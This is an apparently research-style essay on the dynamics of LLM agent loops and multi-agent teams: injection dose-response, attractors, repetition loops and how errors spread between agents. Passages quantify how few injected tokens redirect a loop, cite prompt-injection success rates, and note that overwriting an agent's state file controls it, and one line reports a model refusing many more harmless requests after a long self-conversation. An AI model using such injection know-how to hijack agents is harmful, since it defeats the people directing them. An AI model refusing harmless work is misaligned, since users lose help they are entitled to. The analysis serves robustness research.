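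The test needs many runs to measure an effect precisely. With 100 disturbed and 100 undisturbed pairs, a net effect of about 30 percentage points has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 700 pairs of each kind.

### How much text it takes to move a loop

In the main experiment, the model continued a text in a loop that appended each continuation and kept only the last 12,000 characters. The injected text came from a late step of another run of the same loop. It fitted the loop's style and led towards different content, though it contained no deliberate attack.

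About 35 percent of undisturbed pairs ended in different clusters, which is the floor for the raw switching rate. The raw rate reached 50 percent at about 40 injected tokens, or two sentences (three ways of fitting the curve gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens). That is only 15 points above the floor, so it doesn't mean that two sentences redirected half of all runs. At 400 tokens, the largest amount tested in this loop, the raw rate was near 67 percent, or 32 points above the floor.

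Persistent escape was rarer, reaching only about 36 percent at 400 tokens with the 12,000-character limit. That figure includes ordinary drift, so chance may account for a good part of it. The loop dropped the injected text within 10 to 15 steps, and many runs then returned to their old pattern. When the loop kept its full history, persistent escape passed 50 percent near 400 tokens and leveled off at 75 to 80 percent by 1,500 tokens.

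A stricter score requires the run to end in the same cluster it entered right after the injection. The score stayed near 16 percent with clipped memory. With full history, it was 51 percent at 1,500 tokens, 32 percent at 2,000 and 41 percent at 3,000. Much of this dip comes from the measurement. The clusters are based on the last 4,000 characters, and 1,500 tokens fill about 6,000 characters, so the cluster recorded right after the injection reflects the injected text instead of the model's response to it. After 50 more steps, the three values were 53, 46 and 46 percent, and the remaining dip was no longer distinguishable from chance.

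The content mattered as well as the amount. At high doses with full history, one passage repeated many times led to persistent escape in 54 to 58 percent of runs, compared with 74 to 79 percent for a mixture of passages. Off-topic text had little effect on the loop, with switching rates of 22 to 26 percent. These rates are below the 35 percent floor, so the floor probably varies between batches and needs to be measured for each one.

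In a loop where the model alternates between the roles of user and assistant, five off-topic tokens produced a raw switching rate of 62 percent, and more tokens raised the rate only slightly. This could be because dialogues often switch even without off-topic tokens.

Both models in the study, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-nano, are small and old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published the same dose-response test on a current frontier model. The closest evidence comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In tests reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated attacker had 200 attempts per goal against agents that operate a computer. Without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded on 21 percent of goals against Mythos Preview and 79 percent against the older Claude Opus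 4.6, with both models reasoning before they acted. Newer models can therefore be much harder to hijack, but these success rates don't measure how long a hijacked agent stays off course or how strongly ordinary misleading text affects an agent.

### Why replace-mode loops looked fragile

Replace-mode loops, which keep only the model's latest output, switched clusters in nearly all runs, even after the smallest injection. This was mostly because the injected text overwrote the entire state.

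Suppose a model in a loop keeps paraphrasing a sentence about trains, and we replace that sentence with one about soup. Every later paraphrase will be about soup, because the model is doing what we asked.

When the model read the injected text once but the loop did not store it, switching in replace-mode loops fell by 60 to 80 percentage points, to between 12 and 32 percent. In append-mode loops, it fell by only 14 to 34 points, because the old text remains in the context whether or not the loop stores the new text.

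Anyone who can write to the state of a replace-mode loop can still redirect it easily. If an agent works from a single summary file, a person or program that overwrites the file controls what the agent does next, however robust the model is. The remedy is to restrict who can write to the file.

### Loops that settle and loops that wander

Repeated paraphrasing gives the clearest evidence of attractors in text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The results often alternated between two forms. One sentence about the US Senate began "In this way" after seven rounds, "In this manner" after eight and "In this way" again after nine. Several other words also switched back.

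To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, scoring identical texts as 1. The average was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone does not establish a two-step cycle. Comparisons between all pairs of rounds provide the missing evidence, because even rounds resembled other even rounds and odd rounds resembled other odd rounds.

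The cycle persisted when the experimenters picked one of four prompts at random in each round and when they alternated between four models. It was therefore sturdier than the cycle between 001 and 010 in the three-unit network, which disappeared when the units updated in random order. However, the procedure generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one, which favored repetition.

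Wang and colleagues suggest that cycles arise when a task can undo itself. Paraphrasing a paraphrase can produce the original sentence, as can translating a text into another language and back. Translation scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for rewriting informal text as formal.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* also tested repeated paraphrasing but found that the text settled instead of oscillating. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared letters, while this paper compared embeddings. The same loop can alternate between two wordings while its meaning stays at a fixed point.

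When the prompt instead asked the model to negate the text, the study found no stable cluster. It concludes that the prompt, not the model, determines whether a loop converges or wanders. The effect of the prompt is well supported, because both loops used the same model. But with only one model tested, the comparison cannot rule out that another would behave differently. A loop that is still wandering after 50 steps may also settle later, as some of Jones's loops did after tens of thousands of steps.

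We can compare computer programs exactly, so using them avoids the problem of measuring meaning. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to change a small program 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid change, good or bad, and repeated this for 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs.

They also recorded each program's skeleton, which is its structure without details such as "left" or "right". In 87 percent of the 150 runs, more than 93 percent of the changes led to a skeleton that had already appeared. Each of these runs produced at most about 20 different skeletons, and often repeated a short cycle of them or stayed with one. A conventional algorithm that made random changes, limited to programs of similar size, did not converge in a comparable way, so the small programming language cannot fully explain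 the convergence.

The model received only the current program as input, so it could not detect that it was repeating itself. A coding agent that can read its earlier attempts might repeat itself less, unless its software replaces them with a summary that drops the details.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

The best-known attractor in text appeared when two copies of one model talked to each other without a task. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. Most conversations then moved to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, often with emoji, Sanskrit or stretches of "silence". Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

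The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of tests in which the model had a task or role, including harmful tasks and roles. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching that state, so the attractor depends partly on the copies being unable to stop.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as the repeated amplification of a slight bias. If every message expressed a theme 10 percent more strongly than the one before, the theme would be 17 times as strong after 30 messages. On this account, a model trained differently should have a different bias and drift elsewhere, and later models have done so. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 200 conversations for each of several models:

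| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss: capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols, festive emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

According to the card, the bliss ending disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onward. But *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found it in Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it.

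Different definitions probably explain some of this conflict. Anthropic describes the ending by its capitals, symbols and emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model sort stretches of conversation into phases, and they also counted quieter, meditative talk. They used a different opening instruction too, and ran only five conversations per model. Anyone who claims that an attractor has gone should therefore state the criterion they used to recognize it.

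The conversations also affected the models' behavior on unrelated tasks. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed a finished conversation in the context and then asked hazardous scientific questions. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room for improvement, and rose most after conversations that had reached the bliss state. However, those conversations came mainly from different models than the other conversations did, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. An agent that starts a new task with its old context may therefore behave differently from a copy that starts without it.

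Conversations with an assigned topic appear to settle too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns. After they subtracted each subject's average, each model's conversations tended to end in their own region of the embedding space. Similar regions appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some debates with new random seeds.

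These repeats are better evidence than the study's main separation score. The score divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. It is above 1 whenever the other model's endpoints vary at all, so values above 1 don't by themselves show separate regions, though Ko and Geiping read them that way. Two models whose endpoints had the same center and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

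### What clustering by embeddings can miss

Two texts can be close in an embedding and still contradict each other. In Ko and Geiping's debates between different models, Grok 4.1's messages supporting a proposal became similar to its messages opposing it, though the positions it stated stayed far apart. In an agent's text, "delete the old backup" and "keep the old backup" differ by one word and may well end up in the same cluster.

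The test can also make the opposite error, counting an escape when the agent is still following the same plan. This can happen when a disturbance makes the agent switch from English to French, or from paragraphs to bullet points, since the switch may move it to a different cluster.

The number of clusters also affects the results. If undisturbed runs end in each of n clusters equally often, two independent runs disagree with probability 1 − 1/n. Dividing the same texts into 12 clusters instead of 4 would raise this baseline disagreement from 75 to 92 percent, leaving less room for a disturbance to show an effect. A conclusion is safer if it holds for several numbers of clusters and more than one embedding model, and if the agent's actions, files and final results also support it.

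### Repetition loops that deepen

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over. Farid explains these loops by comparing the model to a ball in a well, which random shaking can throw out. Sampling provides the shaking, and the temperature T is the strength of the shaking. The height of the well's wall is the gap Δ between the model's score for the token that would continue the loop and its score for the best alternative.

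With only these two tokens, the probability of leaving the loop at a given step is

1/(1 + e^(Δ/T))

When the gap Δ is much larger than the temperature T, the model's chance of leaving at each step is almost exactly e^(−Δ/T). This has the same form as the Arrhenius law, which describes how chemical reaction rates depend on temperature. At a temperature of 1, the chance is about 1 in 56 for a gap of 4 and about 1 in 3,000 for a gap of 8.

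The gap grows as a loop repeats, because each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context and raises the probability the model assigns to continuing it. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models, Farid found that escapes followed the Arrhenius law and that the gap grew before leveling off. A loop is therefore easiest to leave at the start, whereas a fixed point in a Boolean network is equally stable however long the network has been there.

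Once the gap has leveled off, we can estimate the temperature at which the model will leave the loop within N tokens. The expected number of escapes in that time is about N e^(−Δ/T), and setting it to 1 gives

T = Δ/ln N

For a gap of 8, the model needs a temperature of about 1.7 to escape the loop within 100 tokens and 0.87 to escape within 10,000. Farid observed that the required temperature fell slowly with length, and that larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop.

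Raising the temperature is only a partial remedy, because too much randomness makes the text incoherent. Farid found that coherent text appeared only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts in none. Of three automatic controls, one raised the temperature when a loop began, one deleted the text back to where the loop started, and one adjusted the temperature continuously. All three eliminated exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the pattern is stored in the context, while the controls act on the sampling.

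Similarly, when Qwen3-0.6B solved grade-school math problems with a limited number of tokens, its accuracy was highest at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures, it kept returning to the same step until it ran out of tokens.

### When an agent reads its own mistakes

A mistake in an agent's context can lead the agent to build on a wrong result, and it may also make new mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In their task, the model looked up numbers in a given list and added them to a running total. They counted a step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

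They then wrote artificial histories with different shares of mistakes and tested the model on the next step. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. This happened in larger models too. But models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the effect, so the result for ordinary models should not be applied directly to current reasoning agents.

We can estimate a growth factor from this kind of experiment. Suppose the probability of a new mistake is a + bf, where f is the share of mistakes among the steps in the context. Then a is the error rate when the context contains no mistakes, and b is the slope of the error rate against f.

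If the context holds the last k steps, one extra mistake raises the error probability by b/k at each of the next k steps. It therefore causes b further mistakes on average, so b is the growth factor. With b = 0.5, one extra mistake results in an average of two mistakes, including itself, before its effect fades. The long-run error rate is a/(1 − b), which in this example is twice a, the rate with a clean history.

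If the context keeps everything, each mistake becomes a smaller share of the history but never drops out. One extra mistake at step m then leads to about (n/m)^b mistakes in total by step n. With b = 0.5, a mistake at step 10 leads to about ten mistakes by step 1,000, while a mistake at step 500 leads to only about 1.4. In this model, early mistakes do the most harm, and the number of mistakes grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

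Real agents will depart from this simple model because a failed test or an error message can show the agent its mistake and improve its next step. A mistake the agent has corrected may also affect it differently from one it hasn't noticed. It makes sense to measure b separately for these two cases, using histories from the agent's actual work and the memory limits it will have in use.

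## Testing whether an error spreads from agent to agent

A team of agents resembles a Boolean network more closely than a single agent does. The agents are separate, countable units, and the software determines which agent reads whose messages. For any one false claim, such as a wrong version number, we can also assign each agent a 1 if it relies on the claim and a 0 if it doesn't.

### The growth condition

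*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model similar to those for epidemics to predict whether such a claim spreads. An agent that reads one message from an agent with the error adopts the error with probability β. An agent that has the error drops it with probability δ per round. The wiring is a matrix A whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 otherwise.

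Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has the error. One round later, this probability is

sᵢ′ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The first term is the probability that agent i already had the error and keeps it. The second is the probability that it didn't have the error but adopts it now. The product over all the agents that agent i reads is the probability that none of them passes the error on.

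While the error is rare, 1 − sᵢ is close to 1 and the square bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. For the whole list of probabilities, s, this gives

s′ ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. After many rounds, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets determines how fast the list grows or shrinks, so

growth factor = (1 − δ) + βρ(A)

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the wiring matrix. The error grows at first if this is above 1, or equivalently if βρ(A) is greater than δ.

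Suppose five agents all read one another, so each reads four others. If every agent has the error with probability s, the probabilities for those four sum to 4s, so ρ(A) is 4. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the growth factor is (1 − 0.3) + 0.1 × 4 = 1.1, so the expected number of agents with the error initially rises by about 10 percent per round.

According to the full formula, the error levels off at about 22 percent of the agents and stays there. However, a real team of five can lose the error by chance, when every agent that has it drops it in the same round and no other agent adopts it. Calculating the probabilities for each possible number of affected agents shows that an error that starts with one agent lasts 9.5 rounds on average. A growth factor slightly above 1 is therefore much weaker evidence that an error will persist in a small team than in a large one.

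### How the wiring changes the result

The same five agents can be above or below the border depending on who reads whom. The table again uses β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

| Wiring | ρ(A) | Growth factor | β needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.7 | no value is enough |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.8 | above 0.3 |
| Hub that exchanges messages with four workers | 2 | 0.9 | above 0.15 |
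| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 1.1 | above 0.075 |

In a one-way chain, no message returns to an agent that helped produce it, so ρ(A) is 0 and the error cannot keep growing. Any loop raises ρ(A) to at least 1. A reviewer who sends comments back to the writer creates a loop, although a good reviewer also raises δ.

The Boolean growth factor is a special case of this formula. A unit in Kauffman's network keeps nothing of its old value unless it reads itself, so δ = 1. Each unit reads K inputs, so ρ(A) = K. A changed input changes the output with probability 2p(1 − p), which replaces β. The condition for growth becomes 2p(1 − p)K > 1.

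In a Boolean network, two changed inputs can cancel each other, but in the agent formula each additional message containing the error makes an agent more likely to adopt it. In the agent formula, messages from agents with the correct answer have no effect, because δ is the same whether an agent's neighbors are all right or all wrong. Neither the Boolean formula nor the agent formula includes new errors that arise along the way.

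An error can reach more than a few agents even when the growth factor is below 1. Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each wiring. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that codeword. They then fitted β and δ to the results.

| Wiring | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Growth factor | Agents reached by the end |
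|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2.3 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |

In the chain, the codeword reached almost every agent even though the growth factor was below 1. The growth factor describes what happens after many rounds, and a chain of five agents is too short for that to matter. If each agent in a pipeline acts only once, an error reaches the agent four steps later with probability β⁴. This is 0.01 percent for β = 0.1 but 72 percent for β = 0.92.

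The close fit between the curves and the data is weak support for the model, because Xie and colleagues fitted two adjustable numbers to only four points per wiring. β also ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 across the three wirings, when it should have been similar if it depended only on the agents. We therefore can't measure β on a pair of agents and assume that it holds in a larger team. Because a codeword has no meaning, an agent has no reason to reject it, so the experiment measures copying, which may be very different from believing a false claim.

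In a second experiment, the researchers tested a more realistic error by putting an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. They tested six common software frameworks for agent teams, each with three or four agents. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. In the sixth, an average of 89 percent of agents did.

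In teams with a hub, errors spread much further when they started at the hub. In the LangGraph framework, an error that started with the supervisor reached all agents, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7 percent. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent. The measured ratios were therefore about 10 and 6, but for a hub with three workers the linear formula predicts a ratio of only √3, or about 1.7. This is probably because workers treat a supervisor's message as an instruction, while the supervisor evaluates a worker's message. If so, β should have a different value for each direction.

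### One message or the average of all messages

In the formula, a single message can convince an agent, however many others contradict it. Agents may instead move towards the average of what they read. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested this with opinions instead of factual errors. Its agents answered yes-or-no questions about 56 human values, such as equality and social power, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 10. Before answering, a target agent read five other agents' answers, some of which the researchers had pushed towards an extreme.

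The target's score rose roughly linearly with the average score of the answers it had read. The researchers call the slope β too, but it isn't the adoption probability from the growth condition. Across five models, all now old, the slope averaged over the 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3-8B in between.

When agents respond to the average of the others' answers, the growth factor equals the slope. Suppose one of five agents changes its answer. Each of the other four reads an average of four answers, which shifts by a quarter of that change, so their combined response is the slope times the original change. Adding more agents doesn't alter the growth factor, because each reader's average then shifts proportionally less.

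Liu and colleagues then arranged agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the previous layer's answers, and pushed every agent in the first layer towards an extreme. They compared three values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer multiplies the shift by the slope, 90 percent of it remains after five layers for the first value, 7 percent for the second and 0.2 percent for the third. The measured shifts followed the same order, and the first persisted while the last faded within the early rounds. So in this setting, testing a single agent predicted how far a change spread through the team.

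In other wirings, a disturbance had less effect when the disturbed agent was also reading many undisturbed ones. This is consistent with agents averaging their inputs, whereas the growth condition predicts the opposite effect from extra channels. Real agents probably combine averaging with some response to the number of inputs. Baumann and Starnini's simulated social-media users, for example, responded to both the number and the fraction of their contacts who had shared a post.

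Averaging gives no protection in a pipeline where each agent has only one source. When the researchers gave a value-laden instruction to the planner in a three-agent team, it passed through the drafter and the reviser almost undiminished.

### A threshold that every connected team exceeds

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) proposes three regimes for agents that evaluate one another's work. Preferences fade if the largest eigenvalue of an influence matrix is below 1 (suppression), persist if it is about 1, and take over the team if it is above 1 (cascade). Neither the paper's theorem nor its data supports these three regimes, which resemble the ordered, critical and chaotic regimes of Boolean networks.

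The main experiment used three copies of DeepSeek-chat with different instructions about what makes a good answer. One agent answered each task twice, using two of five strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. Another agent chose the better answer, and the software raised the winning strategy's weight by 8 percent and lowered the loser's by 4 percent. The second agent's influence on the first was the relative change in these weights after 20 rounds. It averaged between 0.14 and 0.30 for the six pairs.

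Liu put these numbers into a matrix with 1s on the diagonal, and its largest eigenvalue was 1.39. For a team of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 1.30. Both values were above 1, so both teams counted as cascades. But if the diagonal entries are 1 and all the others are positive, the largest eigenvalue is always above 1, however weak the influence. Liu acknowledges that this makes the test "nearly tautological".

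The problem is that putting 1s on the diagonal is equivalent to setting δ to 0 in the growth condition. Agents then never lose a preference, so any influence makes it grow. Without the 1s, the eigenvalues are 0.39 and 0.30. Liu recommends leaving out the 1s in future work and writes that this doesn't change the classification, but by the same threshold of 1, both teams would then be in the suppression regime. Leaving them out is equivalent to setting δ to 1, which means agents keep nothing from one round to the next. We would need to know δ to choose between the two versions, and the experiment did not measure it.

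The proof also applies the matrix to each agent's largest strategy weight, which is a problem because the matrix increases these weights even when all strategies are equally popular and there is no preference to spread.

The measurements can't settle the question either, because the coefficient shows how far the weights moved but not in which direction. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average coefficient was 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the team of three different models. The coin flips are a baseline, like the stochastic floor for a single agent, and the real evaluators did not clearly exceed it. Even the coin-flip matrix had an eigenvalue of about 1.19, which would count as a cascade.

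Liu also ran the three DeepSeek agents as a fully connected team and found that their weights became 0.9 to 1.6 percent less even, as measured by entropy. But this was a single run, and the weights had started equal, so any change would have made them less even.

### When later agents remove errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors became rarer as answers passed from agent to agent. The study ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. A hallucination score from 0 to 1 combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment of each claim. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, about 20 percent per step.

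Part of this fall comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, the first agent appears always to have been GPT-5.3 and the third always Llama-3-70B, which had the lowest score of the three models. A separate comparison of all six possible orders helps to distinguish this effect from that of reading earlier answers. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.33 to 0.34, well below the 0.42 it scored when it went first. So reading earlier answers seems to have helped, and ending with Llama lowered the score further, to about 0.27.

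But factual accuracy fell slightly over the three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that later agents corrected 35 percent, made 7 percent worse, and deleted 11 percent. Deleting claims leaves fewer chances for error, but it can also remove correct information. A single agent that could look up documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain but was more accurate, at 0.80 in one comparison and 0.82 in another.

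These results are consistent with the spread of the outdated notice, because the agents had different knowledge to draw on and different tasks. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognize a false claim about it, but it can't know from its training which data source a company currently uses, so a reviewer has to look this up or trust the notice. One team was improving an answer, while the others were building on instructions. In the formula, evidence and a request to check the work should lower β and raise δ, while an order from a supervisor should raise β. The growth factor for a team of agents therefore depends on the kind of error and the workflow, and we have to measure it for the ones we care about.

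### Copies of one model fail together

The weakest assumption in the growth condition is that agents adopt and correct errors independently. Many teams consist of copies of one model with different role instructions, so if one copy adopts a false claim, the others probably will too.

This can make an average growth factor misleading. Suppose five fully connected copies adopt one error in ten with β = 0.6 and never adopt the other nine. With δ = 0.3, the growth factor is 3.1 for the errors they can adopt, but the average β of 0.06 gives a growth factor of 0.94, which makes the team look safe. Copies may also be slow to correct the errors they adopt, which would make δ lower for those errors.

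Reviewers have the same problem. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, only 0.8 percent of errors get past all three. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same errors, 20 percent get past, the same as with one reviewer.

Copies of an agent can share an error without communicating. If five agents each have a 5 percent chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that all five make it is about 3 in 10 million if they are independent, but 5 percent if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Planting an error in one agent and tracking its spread would not detect these shared errors, because they are in every agent from the start.

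Jamshidi and colleagues provide some evidence that using different models helps reduce hallucination. The hallucination score fell from 0.418 to 0.371 when a model revised its own answer, while the chain of three different models scored 0.272. However, the chain ended with the model that had the lowest score, so the gain may not come from diversity alone. They also note that a language model used as a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it evaluates.

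Giving copies of a model different roles may make them look more independent than they are. In *ValueFlow*, peers influenced Qwen3-8B agents more strongly when each peer answered as a person from a different country and field, even though the average opinion was about the same. The peers were also Qwen3-8B, so an agent may treat several versions of one model's opinion as separate pieces of evidence.

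We can test for shared errors before the agents exchange any messages by asking each agent the same questions separately. If two agents are each wrong on 20 percent of the questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 percent. If both are wrong on 15 percent, most of their errors are shared. Some of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for every model, so we should also compare the agents with a different model and check whether the wrong answers are identical.

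## Deciding what can be forecast, and how far ahead

Someone responsible for a coding agent might want to forecast its exact path, such as which file it will edit at step 1,000. They might only need to know what type of behavior it will have settled into by then, such as working normally or endlessly repeating a failed fix. Or they might want a long-run average, such as the share of steps that produce an error.

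A system can be easy to forecast in one of these ways and practically impossible to forecast in another. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69. Two runs that start 10⁻¹⁶ apart typically differ by more than 0.01 after about 47 steps. Yet for almost every starting value, x is below 0.25 for one third of the time in the long run. We can forecast how often x will be below 0.25 over a million steps, even though we can't forecast its value at step 50.

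| Regime | Exact path | Attractor or type of behavior | Long-run averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Usually, once early differences have died out | Usually, except near the edge of a basin | Yes, for a known attractor |
| Critical | Often, but a rare large avalanche can ruin the forecast | Hard in large networks, which have very many attractors | Mostly, because most units are frozen |
| Chaotic | For a limited number of steps | Often, if a few large basins cover most states | Usually, once the run has settled |

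An average measured on one attractor may not hold on another. The average can also change late in a run. For example, some of Jones's loops that looked chaotic became periodic after tens of thousands of steps.

### The horizon for the exact path

In a chaotic system with continuous states, a small difference δ between the assumed and the true starting state grows to about δe^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose we can tolerate a difference of D. Setting δe^(λt) equal to D and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

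t = ln(D/δ)/λ

The following horizons assume λ = 0.3 per step and D = 0.01. The three starting differences are roughly the rounding errors of three common number formats for values near 1.

| Starting difference | Number format | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | float64 | 107 steps |
| 10⁻⁷ | float32 | 38 steps |
| 0.004 | bfloat16 | 3 steps |

Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only ln(10)/0.3, or about 7.7 steps, to the forecast horizon. To double the horizon from 38 steps to 77, we would have to shrink the starting difference by a factor of a hundred thousand. Halving λ would also double the horizon, so making a system less chaotic can be more useful than measuring it better.

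The formula includes only the initial error, but a computer rounds at every step. If all the rounding errors push in the same direction, they shorten a long horizon by about 4.5 steps at λ = 0.3. The growth rate also varies along a run, so the formula gives a typical horizon, not a guaranteed one.

A Boolean network is a special case because we can know its state exactly. We can then forecast any step by running the network, although there may be no faster way. But if one unit in 10,000 is wrong at the start and the growth factor is 1.5, the damage reaches 1 percent of the units after about 11 steps, unless it dies out first.

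Random sampling rules out exact forecasts for most agents much sooner. Even if the most probable token always had a probability of 90 percent, the chance of sampling it 100 times in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. We can replay a finished run if we stored its random draws, but we can't forecast a new run this way because the software hasn't made those draws yet.

### When one unit's past determines its future

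Chaos limits forecasts that start from a slightly wrong state, but other forecasts may still be possible. In *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026) studied the large random networks that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analyzed in 1988. They asked whether an observer of a single unit could predict its future without seeing the other units or knowing the wiring.

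This seems impossible, because the combined input from thousands of unseen chaotic units looks like random noise. But they showed that in an infinitely large network with certain activation functions, a unit's exact past determines its entire future. (The activation function is the curve that relates a unit's input to its output.)

These units can be forecast because their signals are extremely smooth. Any signal can be described as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the strength of the waves falls exponentially or faster as the frequency rises, the signal's past determines its future, by a classical result called the Paley–Wiener criterion. A pure sine wave is the simplest example, since a short stretch of it is enough to continue it forever. If the strength falls too slowly, the signal keeps receiving new input that cannot be predicted from its past.

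| Activation function | Strength of high frequencies | Does the exact past fix the future? |
|---|---|---|
| erf, an S-shaped curve | falls exponentially | yes |
| tanh | falls more slowly than exponentially | no |
| ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with 0 | falls as a power of the frequency | no |
| ReLU smoothed with a bell curve | falls exponentially | yes |

Erf and tanh look almost the same on a graph, so the result depends on very fine details of the curve.

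The new result is consistent with the positive Lyapunov exponent because it assumes a perfect record of one unit's past, while the exponent describes how two slightly different network states diverge. Two units with almost identical pasts can still have very different futures.

In practice, every record has limited resolution. Yadav and colleagues split the information in a unit's past into independent components, ordered from coarse to fine. If a forecast uses the first p components, its horizon grows only as log p, just as slowly as in the horizon formula. If 10 components were enough to forecast one second ahead, two seconds would take about 100 and three seconds about 1,000.

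The method worked on a simulated network of 10,000 erf units, where its forecast from one unit's past stayed accurate for longer than a forecast that treated the signal as ordinary noise with the same correlation time.

These networks have random weights and no outside input, so the theorem does not cover a trained model. Even in the random networks, weak outside noise makes part of the signal unpredictable. For a trained recurrent network, Yadav and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly the signal falls off at high frequencies, as a sign of how much hidden regularity a forecast could use.

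### Unpredictable outcomes in an ordered system

Stable attractors don't guarantee a good forecast either. In Backour's model of two competing tokens with L = 4, where u′ = tanh(2u), runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end at different stable fixed points, near 0.96 and −0.96 respectively.

Suppose we can measure u to within 0.01 and the starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then we can't tell which fixed point the run will reach for about 1 percent of starts. Measuring ten times more precisely reduces this to 0.1 percent. Better measurement therefore helps much more here than it does when predicting the exact path of a chaotic system.

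### How noise moves a system between attractors

Noise during a run can also move a system to another attractor. In *Dynamics of attractor transitions in Boolean networks under noise*, Min, Choi and Laubenbacher (2026) treat these moves as transitions with fixed probabilities. For every state on an attractor, they flip each unit once, run the network, and record which attractor it reaches. The share of flips that lead from one attractor to another is the transition probability.

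For our three-unit network, this gives the following table.

| Attractor before the flip | Ends at 000 | Ends on the cycle | Ends at 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Cycle of 001 and 010 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From 000, the network reaches 111 after an average of about two flips. It then stays there, as long as it has time to settle between flips. In the long run, it spends practically all its time at 111, even though the basin of 111 contains only five of the eight states. If the noise reset all three units at random, the network would end at 111 after five eighths of the resets. So basin sizes predict the effect of complete resets but can be misleading for small disturbances.

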